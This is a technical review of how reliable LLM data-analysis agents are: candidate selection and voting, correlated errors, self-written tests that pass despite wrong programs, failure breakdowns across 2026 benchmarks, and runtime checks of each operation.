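| selects the names | a list of names | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| counts the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| counts the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| uses a column that does not exist | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

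The most probable program returns a list, but the question asks "how many". The two counting programs both return 5 and have a combined score of 0.35, so 5 is the selected answer. With a Codex model, LEVER raised accuracy from 75.3% to 81.9% on Spider and from 53.0% to 65.8% on WikiTableQuestions.

Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell by 6.6 points when the verifier was not given the program's result. But even with the result, the verifier was better at distinguishing a list from a number than one plausible number from another. Its estimates were unreliable on three of the four question sets when it compared the highest-ranked programs, which tended to return results of similar type and size.

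Adding up the products hardly helped in SQL and sometimes made results worse, because wrong queries often return 0 or an empty table, and the combined total for many such queries can exceed the total for a correct one. The training labels depended only on a program's result, so programs that reached the right result through faulty logic were labeled correct, and the verifier learned to accept similar mistakes.

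### When candidates share their mistakes

How much a vote helps depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose that each of five programs is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that all wrong programs return the same wrong result. The vote succeeds if at least three programs are right, which has the probability

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

The vote would succeed about 97% of the time if no two wrong programs returned the same result, because two correct programs would then be enough to win. But if every program reflects a misreading of the same 30% of questions and is correct on the rest, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single program.

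| Errors | One program | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| All misread the same 20% of questions, and each fails independently on one in eight of the rest | 70% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| All misread the same 30% of questions | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The single-program score is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell how much voting would add. Voting can lower accuracy on hard questions. If each program has only a 40% chance of being right and the wrong ones all give the same answer, a majority vote among five programs is right 31.7% of the time.

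Long before language models, engineers used N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a separately tested program.

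The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from the same gap in knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different arrangements. Neither fault came from the specification. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had found in their preliminary analysis involved versions from both universities. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development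 environment would do little to reduce such faults. Small changes to a prompt may likewise do little to make a model's errors independent.

Knight and Leveson stressed that their experiment did not show voting to be useless. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of how much a vote among three versions helps. A version chosen at random failed on about 702 cases in a million, while a random group of three lacked a correct majority on about 37. If versions had failed independently, the second figure would have been about one. Voting therefore reduced failures by a factor of about 19, rather than more than 600. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which revisits the experiment with programs written by AI agents, also found that failures overlapped and that voting helped on average.

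Different language models also make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so better models may leave less for a vote to correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the models was right on 98.4%. The best single model reached 90.5%, but this comparison puts voting at a disadvantage because weaker models had an equal vote and nobody knows in advance which model will be best.

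These figures come from multiple-choice tests, which offer few wrong answers. Wrong numerical results in data analysis can vary far more. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a measure that would suit such results. Two models each answer a question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers. The measure leaves out pairs in which both answers are right and takes the share of the remaining pairs that have the same wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 100. If one model returns 80 three times and 100 twice, and the other returns 80 four times and 100 once, both are right in 2 pairs, and 12 of the remaining 23 (52%) share the error. If a third model returned 120, that would count as a failure but not as one shared with the models that returned 80.

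### GRACE and the choice between pandas programs

Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, tested selection on data analysis itself. Their system answers questions about a table in four stages:

1. An agent looks at the first 20 rows and describes every column.
2. Up to four agents use this description to write separate Python programs. They run them and repair any that crash. All but the first receive an extra instruction intended to vary their approach.
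3. When there are at least three results, a model compares them in pairs, listing defects in both before it picks a winner, until two remain.
4. A final check, the guardrail, picks one result or rejects them all. After a rejection, the agents receive criticism and try again.

The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did all of this work. The agents also shared one description of the columns, so a mistake in it could reach every candidate. These are the results on 246 questions from InfiAgent-DABench, the benchmark of data files from which the regression example came:

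| Agents | No retries | Up to 4 retries | Up to 10 retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 56.1% | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 61.8% | 68.3% | 70.3% |

One agent with up to four retries scored within four points of the best result and used only about 10% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than a single attempt. On DataBench, a set of simpler questions about real tables, the best setting raised accuracy from 69.8% to 85.0%.

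The gain from 39.0% to 70.7% says little about selection, because the larger settings also generated more programs. Picariello and colleagues therefore applied several selection methods to the same candidates in a separate run with four agents. The 246 questions led to 263 choices because rejected groups were tried again:

| Method | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Random | 62.9% |
| Vote on results | 63.1% |
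| GRACE's pairwise comparison and guardrail | 66.9% |
| Perfect choice | 77.6% |

GRACE's method beat voting by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.3. Even a random choice among the candidates was right far more often than the single agent in the first table, perhaps because that agent could not try again when the guardrail rejected its result.

Voting did no better than chance, but this has much to do with how the researchers counted agreement. Two results agreed only if they matched in type, shape, columns and a preview of the contents. In 63.9% of the choices no two candidates matched, although on average 2.32 of 3.66 were correct. So many correct results must have differed in form, for example in a column name or an extra column. A vote on the requested value alone might have done better. Disagreement is also a poor reason to withhold an answer unless the agent first puts results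 into a common form.

Failures in analysis code also cluster strongly within groups. With about 63% of candidates right and fewer than four in a group, only about 3% of groups would have no right answer if failures were independent, but 22.4% had none. Some of this clustering must come from questions that are hard for any agent, and some may come from faulty reference answers. Adding more candidates of the same kind would therefore yield right answers to fewer additional questions than the average success rate suggests.

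### The limit of resampling

An agent can also draw programs one at a time and stop at the first that a verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that a program is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right program, and f its false-pass rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Of all the programs drawn, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The precision, meaning the share of accepted programs that are right, is

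precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.7, t = 0.95 and f = 0.5, this gives 0.665 / 0.815, or 81.6%. Drawing up to three programs instead of one raises the chance that the verifier accepts something from 81.5% to 99.4%, but an accepted program is no more likely to be right, because the formula does not depend on the number of draws.

Lowering the verifier's false-pass rate raises precision much more than accepting more correct programs does. If the verifier accepted every correct program, precision would rise only to 82.4%. If it accepted a quarter of wrong programs instead of half, precision would be 89.9%.

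The formula assumes that every question is equally hard, which is the favourable case. Suppose again that every program misreads the same 30% of questions, and that the verifier has a 50% chance of accepting each wrong program, independent of its earlier decisions. After one draw, 81.6% of accepted programs are right, and 18.5% of questions have no answer. If the agent draws up to five times, about 99% of questions get an answer, but only 70.7% of the answers are right, because the extra draws mostly give wrong programs more chances to pass. A verifier that always made the same decision on the same mistake would avoid this decline, but resampling would then gain almost nothing.

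GRACE's guardrail, for example, accepted 176 right results and 70 wrong ones, a precision of 71.5%. The system was fairly good at ranking candidates, choosing a right one in 86.3% of the groups that had one, but it seldom rejected a group that had none. It accepted a result from 94.6% of the groups with at least one right candidate and from 89.8% of the groups without one. The share of groups containing a right candidate therefore rose only from 77.6% before the guardrail to 78.5% among the groups it accepted.

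### Tests that repeat the mistake

Tests that the agent writes itself are a convenient verifier because they run automatically and each one clearly passes or fails. *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such tests work on 30 tasks derived from TPC-DS, a standard set of queries for data warehouses. For each task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a plan, a program in PySpark (a Python library for large tables) and a set of tests, without seeing the reference SQL or its result.

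The researchers compared three procedures. The first stopped after one attempt. The second allowed up to two revisions in response to failed tests. The third also listed the requirements in the task description, checked whether the plan, code and tests met them, and revised all three.

| Procedure | Passed their own tests | Matched the reference |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
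| Revision after failed tests | 29 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Revision after a check of requirements | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Strict comparison explains few of the mismatches behind the last procedure's score of zero. The comparison required the same column names, data types and column order as the reference, which the task descriptions did not always reveal. The researchers first labelled 15 mismatches as differences in column names and three as differences in numerical precision. They then renamed columns by position, converted numbers to a common type and sorted the rows, and found that only two of the 30 mismatches were due to column names alone and none to precision alone. A third output seemed to match, but only because its program returned 94 rows on the second run instead of the original 100. The other 27 still differed from the reference.

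Not all of those 27 are proven analysis mistakes, because some of the remaining differences may involve unstated conventions, such as how to mark subtotals. The researchers also could not reproduce the sources of two references by rerunning the SQL. The pattern held without those two tasks, since the other 28 had 77 passing sets of tests across the three procedures and still no match.

Several errors were clearly substantive. One program used the list price of a single item instead of the price multiplied by the quantity, and it passed all ten of its final tests. Test data can easily hide this error, for example when every sale has the same quantity, because the ratio between two years' totals is then the same with either price. In a later run, another program used the multiplied price where the task called for the single-item price. This inflated monthly sales about 50-fold, and the program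 passed all 16 tests.

Liu and colleagues use the term "interpretive lock-in" for this pattern, in which a mistaken or incomplete reading of the task carries over from the plan to the code and the tests, and remains after revision. They counted 52 unmet requirements in the programs from the last procedure. Of these, 24 had no test. The other 28 had tests that passed anyway, for instance because the tests took the expected column names from the program itself.

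Since none of the programs matched, the share that passed is the false-pass rate by this strict standard, and it rose from 73% to 97% and then to 100%. With f = 1 and t = 1, the formula for precision reduces to p, so passing the tests would give a user no information about whether the program is right. Revising until the tests pass therefore makes them a weaker check, much as repair from error messages removes crashes but not misreadings.

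The study used only one model and one main run per task. Its three procedures differed in several respects at once, so it cannot show which feature caused which change. When the researchers generated everything again for ten tasks, none of the 30 programs matched, and all 25 that passed their tests were false passes. But they chose those tasks after seeing the first results, so the rerun shows that the problem recurs but doesn't measure how common it is.

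*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in ordinary software. Models completed tests in which simulated parts stand in for real ones, such as a payment service. Letting the same model work as an agent raised the share of Java test cases that passed from 44.1% to between 71.2% and 88.7%, but the agents' tests were not consistently closer to human developers' tests or better at detecting faults.

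Liu and colleagues recommend writing the checks from the task description before seeing any code, and keeping them fixed during revision. They also recommend using test data, such as sales with unequal prices or customers with no matching orders, for which likely misreadings of the task would produce different results. Altered databases expose spurious queries in the same way. Neither measure helps if the description is ambiguous, as the manager's request was.

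### No right program, or the wrong choice

A system that generates several programs can fail because none of them is right or because it picks the wrong one. A better verifier can correct only the second kind of failure. *SciNav* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) separates these failures for an agent that writes programs for scientific data analysis. The agent generates several plans, turns them into code, debugs and revises the programs, and bases its final choice on a language model's pairwise comparisons of them.

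Zhang and Sun examined a random sample of failed tasks from ScienceAgentBench. They report 20 tasks, but their percentages fit 19:

| Cause of failure | Share | Tasks, if there were 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs ran, but none was right | 68.4% | 13 |
| No program ran | 15.8% | 3 |
| A right program existed, but SciNav did not choose it | 15.8% | 3 |

With so few tasks, a 95% interval for the share of failures caused by selection runs from about 6% to 38%. Some tasks in the first row may also have been solved correctly, since this benchmark's scoring code has rejected right solutions. GRACE has a larger sample, with 87 choices that did not yield a right answer. In 59 of these there was no right candidate to choose, in 17 GRACE picked a wrong candidate over a right one, and in 11 it rejected a group that contained a right one. Failure to generate a right candidate therefore accounts for about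 two thirds of the failures in GRACE and perhaps five sixths in SciNav. Ni and colleagues had already found that this was also the main cause of LEVER's failures.

Selection still matters somewhat. With a version of GPT-4o, SciNav succeeded on 18.6% of tasks when it compared programs in pairs, 16.2% when the model scored each program separately and 15.2% when it chose at random. A scoring guide based on the correct program raised the success rate to 21.1%, which still left nearly four fifths of the tasks failing. Zhang and Sun suggest generating more initial programs or revising them more often, and in a small test five starting programs did better than one. Extra programs are most useful when they are based on different interpretations of the question. If they all measure popularity by enrolment when the user meant ratings, the agent needs information that another sample cannot provide.

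The older methods assumed that a model which fails once may succeed on another attempt. This holds for data agents, since GRACE's groups contained a correct candidate more often than a randomly chosen candidate was correct. The methods also assumed that wrong programs would seldom agree with one another or with the tests, which fails when the programs are based on the same misreading. Working in steps makes this more likely. Suppose an agent loads the three customers with a query that drops the one whose plan is missing. If it then writes five programs to compute the average from that result, all five return 100. Their agreement is evidence only about the last step. For it to be evidence about the whole analysis, each candidate would have to start again from the original table.

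## Where multi-step data agents fail

A single-query parser receives a question with a list of tables and columns and writes one program. A data agent often receives only the question and access to a folder or a few databases. It has to find the right files, infer their structure, build intermediate tables and carry its earlier choices into later steps. Each of these tasks introduces a different kind of mistake.

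### What the agent has to work out

Suppose someone asks for the five most common genres of TV shows, and the folder holds the catalogues of several streaming services. Every catalogue has a genre column, so an agent that opens the wrong one still returns five believable genres. *CODA-BENCH* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents find the right files. It gave agents 1,009 questions, each with a file system averaging 980 files. A typical question needs one or two of those files, and the rest cover related subjects. The agents got no file names. In the best result, from June 2026, GPT-5.5 used exactly the right files for 83.0% of the questions and answered 61.1% correctly. So for at least 21.9% of the questions, it had the right files and still gave a wrong answer.

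Once the agent has its files, it has to infer what the columns mean and how the tables fit together. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, interviewed six companies building data agents and then recreated the companies' difficulties in the Data Agent Benchmark (DAB). Answering each of its 104 questions requires at least two databases. The same book may be listed as `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other, and its publication date may appear inside a sentence of description.

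The agents nearly always wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, to extract values from such sentences. A pattern for "MALE" also matches the end of "FEMALE", so one agent recorded the wrong sex for some patients. Another agent's pattern for a publication year matched part of an ISBN.

Identifiers that almost match are just as risky. DAB's government contract data imitates scanning errors by swapping characters such as 0 and O. Each such character has about a 10% chance of being swapped, independently in each table. If a contract number has eight of them, only about a fifth of the pairs still match. An ordinary join runs without an error but totals only that fifth. When Ma and colleagues withheld the hint about these errors, the agents never discovered them. The agents also made fewer tool calls than they did with the hint, presumably because nothing looked wrong.

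Intermediate tables can lead to errors because a join can change what a row stands for. If one order has three items and another has one, joining orders to items gives four rows. With a freight charge of 5 on each item, the average is 10 per order but 5 per row. In *Can Codex Handle Real-World Data Analysis?*, Qiu, Wei and Yan (2026) found that joins were the most common source of silent errors in the business tasks they gave to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of their examples is a CODA-Bench question about the average freight cost per order. They fault Codex for dividing by the number of distinct orders, because the reference divides by the rows of the joined table, though many analysts would consider Codex's method correct. Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark's questions backwards from results in published notebooks, so a notebook's unusual choice can become the reference answer.

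An agent also has to keep track of which choices still apply. Suppose the manager from the three-customer example, who wanted trials excluded, asks what the average revenue would be with trials included. The agent rebuilds its table with all three customers and reports 66.67. The manager then asks for the highest revenue per plan. This answer should exclude trials again, but the table in memory now includes them.

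Xu, Lu and colleagues built the LongDS benchmark around such changes (*LongDS-Bench*, 2026). In one session of 36 requests about Netflix's markets, request 24 requires the top markets from request 23 but their scores from request 12, before a penalty changed those scores.

### How the failures divide

Ma and colleagues ran three agents five times on each DAB question. The benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the figures here come from a revision no older than late May. The researchers took one wrong run per question and agent, 196 in all, and had GPT-5 label them with failure types that two of them had defined by reading failed runs. GPT-5.4 then repeated the labelling. Among runs that finished with a wrong answer, the shares were:

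| Failure | Labelled by GPT-5 | Labelled by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data selected | 11% | 13% |
| No real attempt | 1% | 1% |

A plan is wrong if it would give the wrong answer even when coded perfectly. For example, one agent needed to find the average rating of books by decade, and it took the average of the books' average ratings. If a decade has one book with a single rating of 5 and another with nine ratings of 3, that method gives 4.0, while the average of all ten ratings is 3.2.

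The two judges agree that agents seldom chose the wrong data, but they differ on whether faulty plans or faulty code caused more failures. When one of the researchers labelled 30 runs by hand, only 20 labels fully matched GPT-5's. The combined share for plans and code, 88% by one judge and 86% by the other, is therefore more reliable than the separate share for either. Plans and code can also fail together. According to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*, a July 2026 article that discusses the benchmark, agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it after the data contradicted it.

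In CODA-Bench, where agents have to search among hundreds of files, wrong data accounts for much more. Zhang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 failures by hand. They compared GPT-5.5 with Kimi-K2.6, a model with downloadable weights, and ran both in OpenHands, a harness. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools. The table also converts each share of failures into a share of all questions, using each model's failure rate (40.3% for GPT-5.5 and 56.2% for Kimi-K2.6):

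| Cause | GPT-5.5: share of failures | GPT-5.5: share of all questions | Kimi-K2.6: share of failures | Kimi-K2.6: share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong analysis code | 44.0% | 17.7% | 34.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong or missing files | 33.0% | 13.3% | 40.7% | 22.9% |
| Misread question or data | 16.5% | 6.6% | 12.0% | 6.7% |
| Crash or timeout | 6.5% | 2.6% | 12.6% | 7.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger models shift more of their errors toward analysis and code. But GPT-5.5 made code errors on a slightly smaller share of all questions than Kimi-K2.6 did. Code errors are GPT-5.5's largest category of failure mainly because it was much better at finding files. The sample is also small. Even with 200 failures from each model, a 95% interval for the difference in the share of failures that came from finding files would run from about −2 to 17 percentage points.

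Sun, Zhong and colleagues sorted failures by the kind of operation in *AgenticDataBench* (July 2026), a benchmark of 344 tasks in 15 fields. About 100 of the tasks came from the financial technology company Ant Group. They paired four harnesses with three models. Operations such as validating data, summarizing it and computing statistics caused the largest share of failures, but the pattern varied by field. Marketing tasks often ran out of time because some harnesses reloaded files of about a gigabyte at every step. In healthcare, unusual file formats caused errors that the agents could not repair. Longer time limits did little to improve the scores.

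Sun and colleagues also counted successful steps, which appears to mean steps that ran without an error. In 11 of the 12 pairings, at least 88% of steps succeeded, yet no pairing scored above 48.8%. Kimi-K2.5 in Codex achieved that top score with by far the lowest share of successful steps, 59.5%. It tried many approaches and used the errors to correct itself.

### Why the shares cannot be pooled

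Averaging these percentages would be meaningless, because each study has its own categories. For example, Ma and colleagues call the agent's averaging of the books' averages a wrong plan. Zhang and colleagues would probably count it as a code error, since that category covers incorrect analysis logic. Sun and colleagues would count it as a failure in data analysis. Xu and colleagues would call it a planning or statistical error at first, and a "cascade error" in every later reply that used the wrong average but made no new mistake.

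The studies also count failures differently. The DAB shares leave out runs that crashed, while the CODA-Bench shares include them. LongDS counts each wrong reply, so one early mistake in a long session can add twenty errors to the total.

Where agents fail also depends on what the benchmark gives them. DAB's agents received descriptions of a handful of databases, and removing both the descriptions and the hints lowered accuracy by only two to five points, because an agent can list a few databases quickly. When there are a thousand files to search, finding the data becomes a large part of the work. A company trying to predict where its own agent will fail can start by checking which benchmark's data most resembles its own.

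### Long sessions

LongDS has 2,225 requests in 68 sessions, an average of 33 per session. Xu and colleagues adapted them from public notebooks on Kaggle, a site where analysts share data and code. The agent works in a Python session that keeps its variables, and its own replies stay in the conversation whether they were right or wrong. In May 2026 the best of five models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, answered 48.45% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenths of the sessions.

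It also depended on what a request did to the state of the analysis:

| Request | Gemini-3.1-Pro | All five models |
|---|---|---|
| Defines something new | 52.4% | 44.4% |
| Changes an earlier definition for good | 41.1% | 32.2% |
| Changes an assumption for one answer only | 36.7% | 28.5% |
| Returns to an earlier version | 33.0% | 22.2% |

A model graded the replies against the references and accepted slightly too many. When people checked 450 of its verdicts, they found that it had accepted 22 wrong answers and rejected nine right ones. At that rate, the five models' average of 41.0% would be about 1.5 percentage points too high.

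Xu and colleagues had Codex label 3,207 wrong replies. The length of the session caused between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of each model's errors. Most often, the agent handled the current request correctly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. It also picked the wrong version of a table or definition fairly often. It forgot a rule less often, so a longer memory alone would not solve the problem.

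The agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request as the sessions went on. Xu and colleagues suggest that the agents relied on tables they had already built and checked less. But the fall in accuracy has several causes. Late requests tend to depend on more of the earlier results, and the researchers removed reminders of earlier filters and definitions, so late requests might be harder even for an agent that had made no mistakes.

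### One clinical analysis, repeated

Benchmarks with hundreds of tasks rarely show how one mistake affects the rest of an analysis. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) focuses on a single published study, which tracked 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. Keane used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three products (a chat, a coding agent and a more autonomous agent) with three levels of instruction, and ran each combination three times. Nine of the 27 runs only proposed research questions, nine wrote a statistical plan and carried it out, and nine received a detailed plan.

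One part of the original study included 5,978 eyes and measured how long they took to reach good vision. When the model wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794 eyes. All six runs in the chat and the coding agent had made the same mistake of using a strict inequality (as if writing > for ≥), which left out 184 eyes at a boundary.

The median time was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whichever group of eyes the run used, so the results gave no sign of the difference. Five of the runs with the smaller group also estimated that each extra letter read on the eye chart at the start multiplies the rate of reaching good vision by 1.075. For five letters that is 1.075<sup>5</sup>, or 1.436, almost identical to the original study's 1.434.

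With the detailed plan, seven of the eight completed runs included the right number of eyes, but a different mistake appeared. The runs included the number of injections in the statistical model, even though the plan contained an instruction to leave it out and the reason for it. In four of the runs, the figure for five letters was between 1.22 and 1.26.

A good plan did not guarantee good code. The two plans by the model that Keane judged best led to the worst programs. One program crashed, and the other included the injections that its plan had ruled out.

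In one run the mistake reached the written conclusions. The agent used Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, where the original had 35,949. This made the statistical model look much better at prediction than it was. The agent also got the direction of another effect backwards, and wrote in its summary that better starting vision was "paradoxically" associated with a shorter period of good vision.

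This evidence comes from one dataset and one model, and the original analysis had its own weaknesses. The repeated boundary mistake still matters for anyone who plans to check an agent by rerunning it, because six runs that agree on 5,794 eyes look like confirmation even when they share the same mistake.

### Twelve steps at 5% each

A common way to reason about long tasks is to multiply. If each step has a chance e of a silent mistake, the share of runs with no mistake after n steps is

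(1 − e)<sup>n</sup>

With a 5% chance and 12 steps, this is 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%. Nearly half the runs contain a mistake, although every single step looks reliable. The calculation assumes that each step carries the same risk whatever happened before, and that the agent never recovers. Changing either assumption makes a large difference:

| Assumption | Runs free of error after 12 steps |
|---|---|
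| Every step has a 5% risk, with no recovery | 54% |
| Half the runs have a 10% risk per step and half have none | 64% |
| Every step has a 5% risk, and an agent in error has a 20% chance per step of putting it right | 81% |

LongDS allows a rough test. The simple model gives an average accuracy of 41.0% over a session of 33 requests if the risk of error is about 6% per request. It then predicts an accuracy of about 88% on the first three requests and 14% on the last three, a fall of about 75 points. The actual fall was nearly 47 points.

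Uneven risk of error explains at least part of the difference. GPT-5.4 answered 77.9% of requests correctly in education and 28.4% in business, so some sessions go wrong early while others stay correct to the end. The risk also changes within a session, as the table of request types shows. A late request also may not depend on earlier wrong results.

The evidence on recovery is weaker. The many cascade errors show that mistakes often persist. Xu and colleagues also wiped GPT-5.4's Python session once, partway through, while leaving the conversation intact. Sessions that had scored low without the wipe improved slightly, and those that had scored high got much worse. The researchers conclude that a reset clears out bad tables but also destroys good ones. However, they sorted the sessions by their scores in the same run they used as the comparison. A session that scored low partly through bad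 luck would tend to improve on any second run, and a lucky one would tend to get worse. Comparing two uninterrupted runs would have shown how much of the pattern was chance.

On DAB, GPT-5.5 was right in 57% of single runs. If each run had an independent 57% chance of being right on every question, at least one of five runs would be right 98.5% of the time. The actual figure was 70%, because the agent kept failing on the same questions.

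The model has two further weaknesses. First, a mistake may not affect the final answer, as the median times in the clinical study show, so the share of error-free runs can be lower than the share of right answers. Second, a "step" has no fixed size. On DAB, GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large program and made 12.7 tool calls per question, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the work into small pieces and made 30.3. Fitting the formula to their accuracies of 57% and 48% gives error risks of 4.3% and 2.4% per call, so the less accurate agent would have the lower risk per call. The formula illustrates the risk of long chains of unchecked work, but it cannot predict how often a particular agent will be right.

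### How much is the task and how much the model

All of these scores belong to models that have since had successors, so they record what agents did in 2026 and do not mark a limit:

| Benchmark | Date | Best result | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDS | May 2026 | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 48.45% | correct replies within long sessions |
| DAB | May 2026 or later | GPT-5.5, 57% | replies that contain the right answer, even beside wrong statements |
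| CODA-Bench | June 2026 | GPT-5.5, 61.1% | exact answers |
| AgenticDataBench | July 2026 | Kimi-K2.5, 48.8% | partial credit for close results |
| DSAgentBench | August 2026 | Claude-4.6-Sonnet, 56.70% | completed workflows |

*DSAgentBench* tests whole data-science workflows in a real computer environment. Every open-source model it tested scored below 1%, although an open-weight model came first in *AgenticDataBench*. The open models in *DSAgentBench* probably struggled more with operating the computer than with analysing data.

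Current performance on older benchmarks is harder to establish. *DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 450 tasks that require an agent to combine payment data with written documentation. In July 2026, Codex solved five of nine DABstep tasks that Qiu and colleagues picked by hand, but nine tasks are too few for a reliable score. By August, Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard* had stopped validating new entries because a second version was due. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on ten DAB questions adapted from KramaBench, a benchmark on collections of files, but this is not a KramaBench score because Ma and colleagues altered the data.

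A single-query system using GPT-4, a much older model than any in the table, scored 91.2% on Spider, so weaker models cannot explain the agents' lower scores. The difference must come from the tasks and how researchers built and scored them. Some of the difference is deliberate, since Zhang and colleagues rewrote questions that models solved too easily, and Ma and colleagues scrambled clean identifiers.

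To measure how much the need to find files lowers accuracy, Zhang and colleagues told agents exactly which files to use on CODA-Bench's 119 hardest questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 68.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 45.4% to 73.1%. (The main results give Claude 42.9% without this help, so its gain may be slightly larger.) The models did not change, so these gains of 24 to 28 points came from making the task easier. Even with the right files, the agents got nearly 30% of the answers wrong.

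Missing definitions account for some of the remaining failures. Qiu and colleagues added the intended definitions to six business tasks that Codex had failed, and it then solved four of them. They did not rerun the tasks without the definitions, so Codex might have solved one or two on a second attempt anyway.

The choice of model also matters. In the same harness on CODA-Bench, Kimi-K2.6 scored 43.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.7%. On 54 of DAB's cheaper questions, also in one harness, GPT-5.2 scored 29% and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 60%. The harness can matter almost as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.6% on AgenticDataBench in Codex, partly because it often stopped before producing a solution, and 46.7% in Smolagents. None of these studies tested one model on both single-query and multi-step versions of the same questions, so they can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

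Single-query benchmarks are based on the assumption that the main difficulty is turning a question into the right computation. That is also true for agents, since faulty plans and code caused nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers in DAB's completed runs, and agents that had the right files still failed about 30% of the hard CODA-Bench questions. But these benchmarks also supply the right tables and start each question from untouched data, whereas agents have to find the tables and then work on the results of their own earlier steps. If an agent mistakenly drops 184 eyes when it selects patients for a report with ten figures, all ten describe the wrong group, yet nine or ten of them may look plausible when each is checked as a separate question.

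## Checking each operation while the agent works

The missing 184 eyes were easier to catch at the step that selected the patients, which took in one table and returned a smaller one. A check at that step can compare the two tables before any later step uses the result.

Reviewing only the finished answer seems to help much less than checking each operation. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman had Claude Haiku 4.5 prepare raw data in a cycle of planning, running, reviewing and retrying. Its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.90. Planning beforehand accounted for 57% of the gain, and reviewing and retrying for about 6%. Much of the rest came from accepting answers that the model had wrapped in the wrong format. The reviewer read the submitted answer and the result of a format check but did not run code on the data. The paper suggests adding that ability next.

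### Ruling out a program by its parts

Researchers in program synthesis check programs before they are complete. Types restrict what an operation accepts, so that an average, for example, takes only a column of numbers. A precondition is a statement that must be true before an operation runs, and a postcondition is one that must be true afterwards. For a filter, the postcondition might be

rows(out) ≤ rows(in) and columns(out) = columns(in)

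*Component-based Synthesis of Table Consolidation and Transformation Tasks from Examples* (2016) describes Morpheus, a tool that uses such statements to write programs in R, a statistics language. The user supplies input tables and the table they want. Morpheus generates a sketch, which is a program with its details left blank, and then fills in the blanks. At both stages, an automated solver checks whether the operations' specifications contradict the tables. Suppose the input has five rows and the wanted table has eight. A filter cannot add rows, so the solver can reject a sketch with only a filter before Morpheus tries any conditions for it.

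A data agent can't check its operations against the wanted table, since that table is what the user is asking for. But a runtime check can still detect when an operation contradicts the data it is about to use. Tables suit this kind of check. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026), a survey, points out that a program can inspect an intermediate table directly, whereas intermediate results from less structured material are harder to predict and score.

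### Typed operators and execution records

*Fail Loudly* describes RADAR (unrelated to a benchmark of the same name), a system that puts a software layer between the model and the data. The model chooses each step but must express it as one of eight typed operators. Scan loads a file, Probe reports the values in chosen columns, Query runs SQL, Python runs code, and Answer submits the result. The other three find files, inspect them with shell commands, and stack several tables into one.

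Every operator has named arguments. A Query must give its SQL, the tables it reads and a name for the table it produces. If a Query joins T1 and T2 on the year and names the result T3, the runtime stores these arguments in an execution record, along with T3's columns and row count. The runtime consults this record when a later operation uses T3. Dutta and Moharir score agents on their recorded computations, and their execution contracts similarly list the filters, joins and metric definition, preferably before the query runs.

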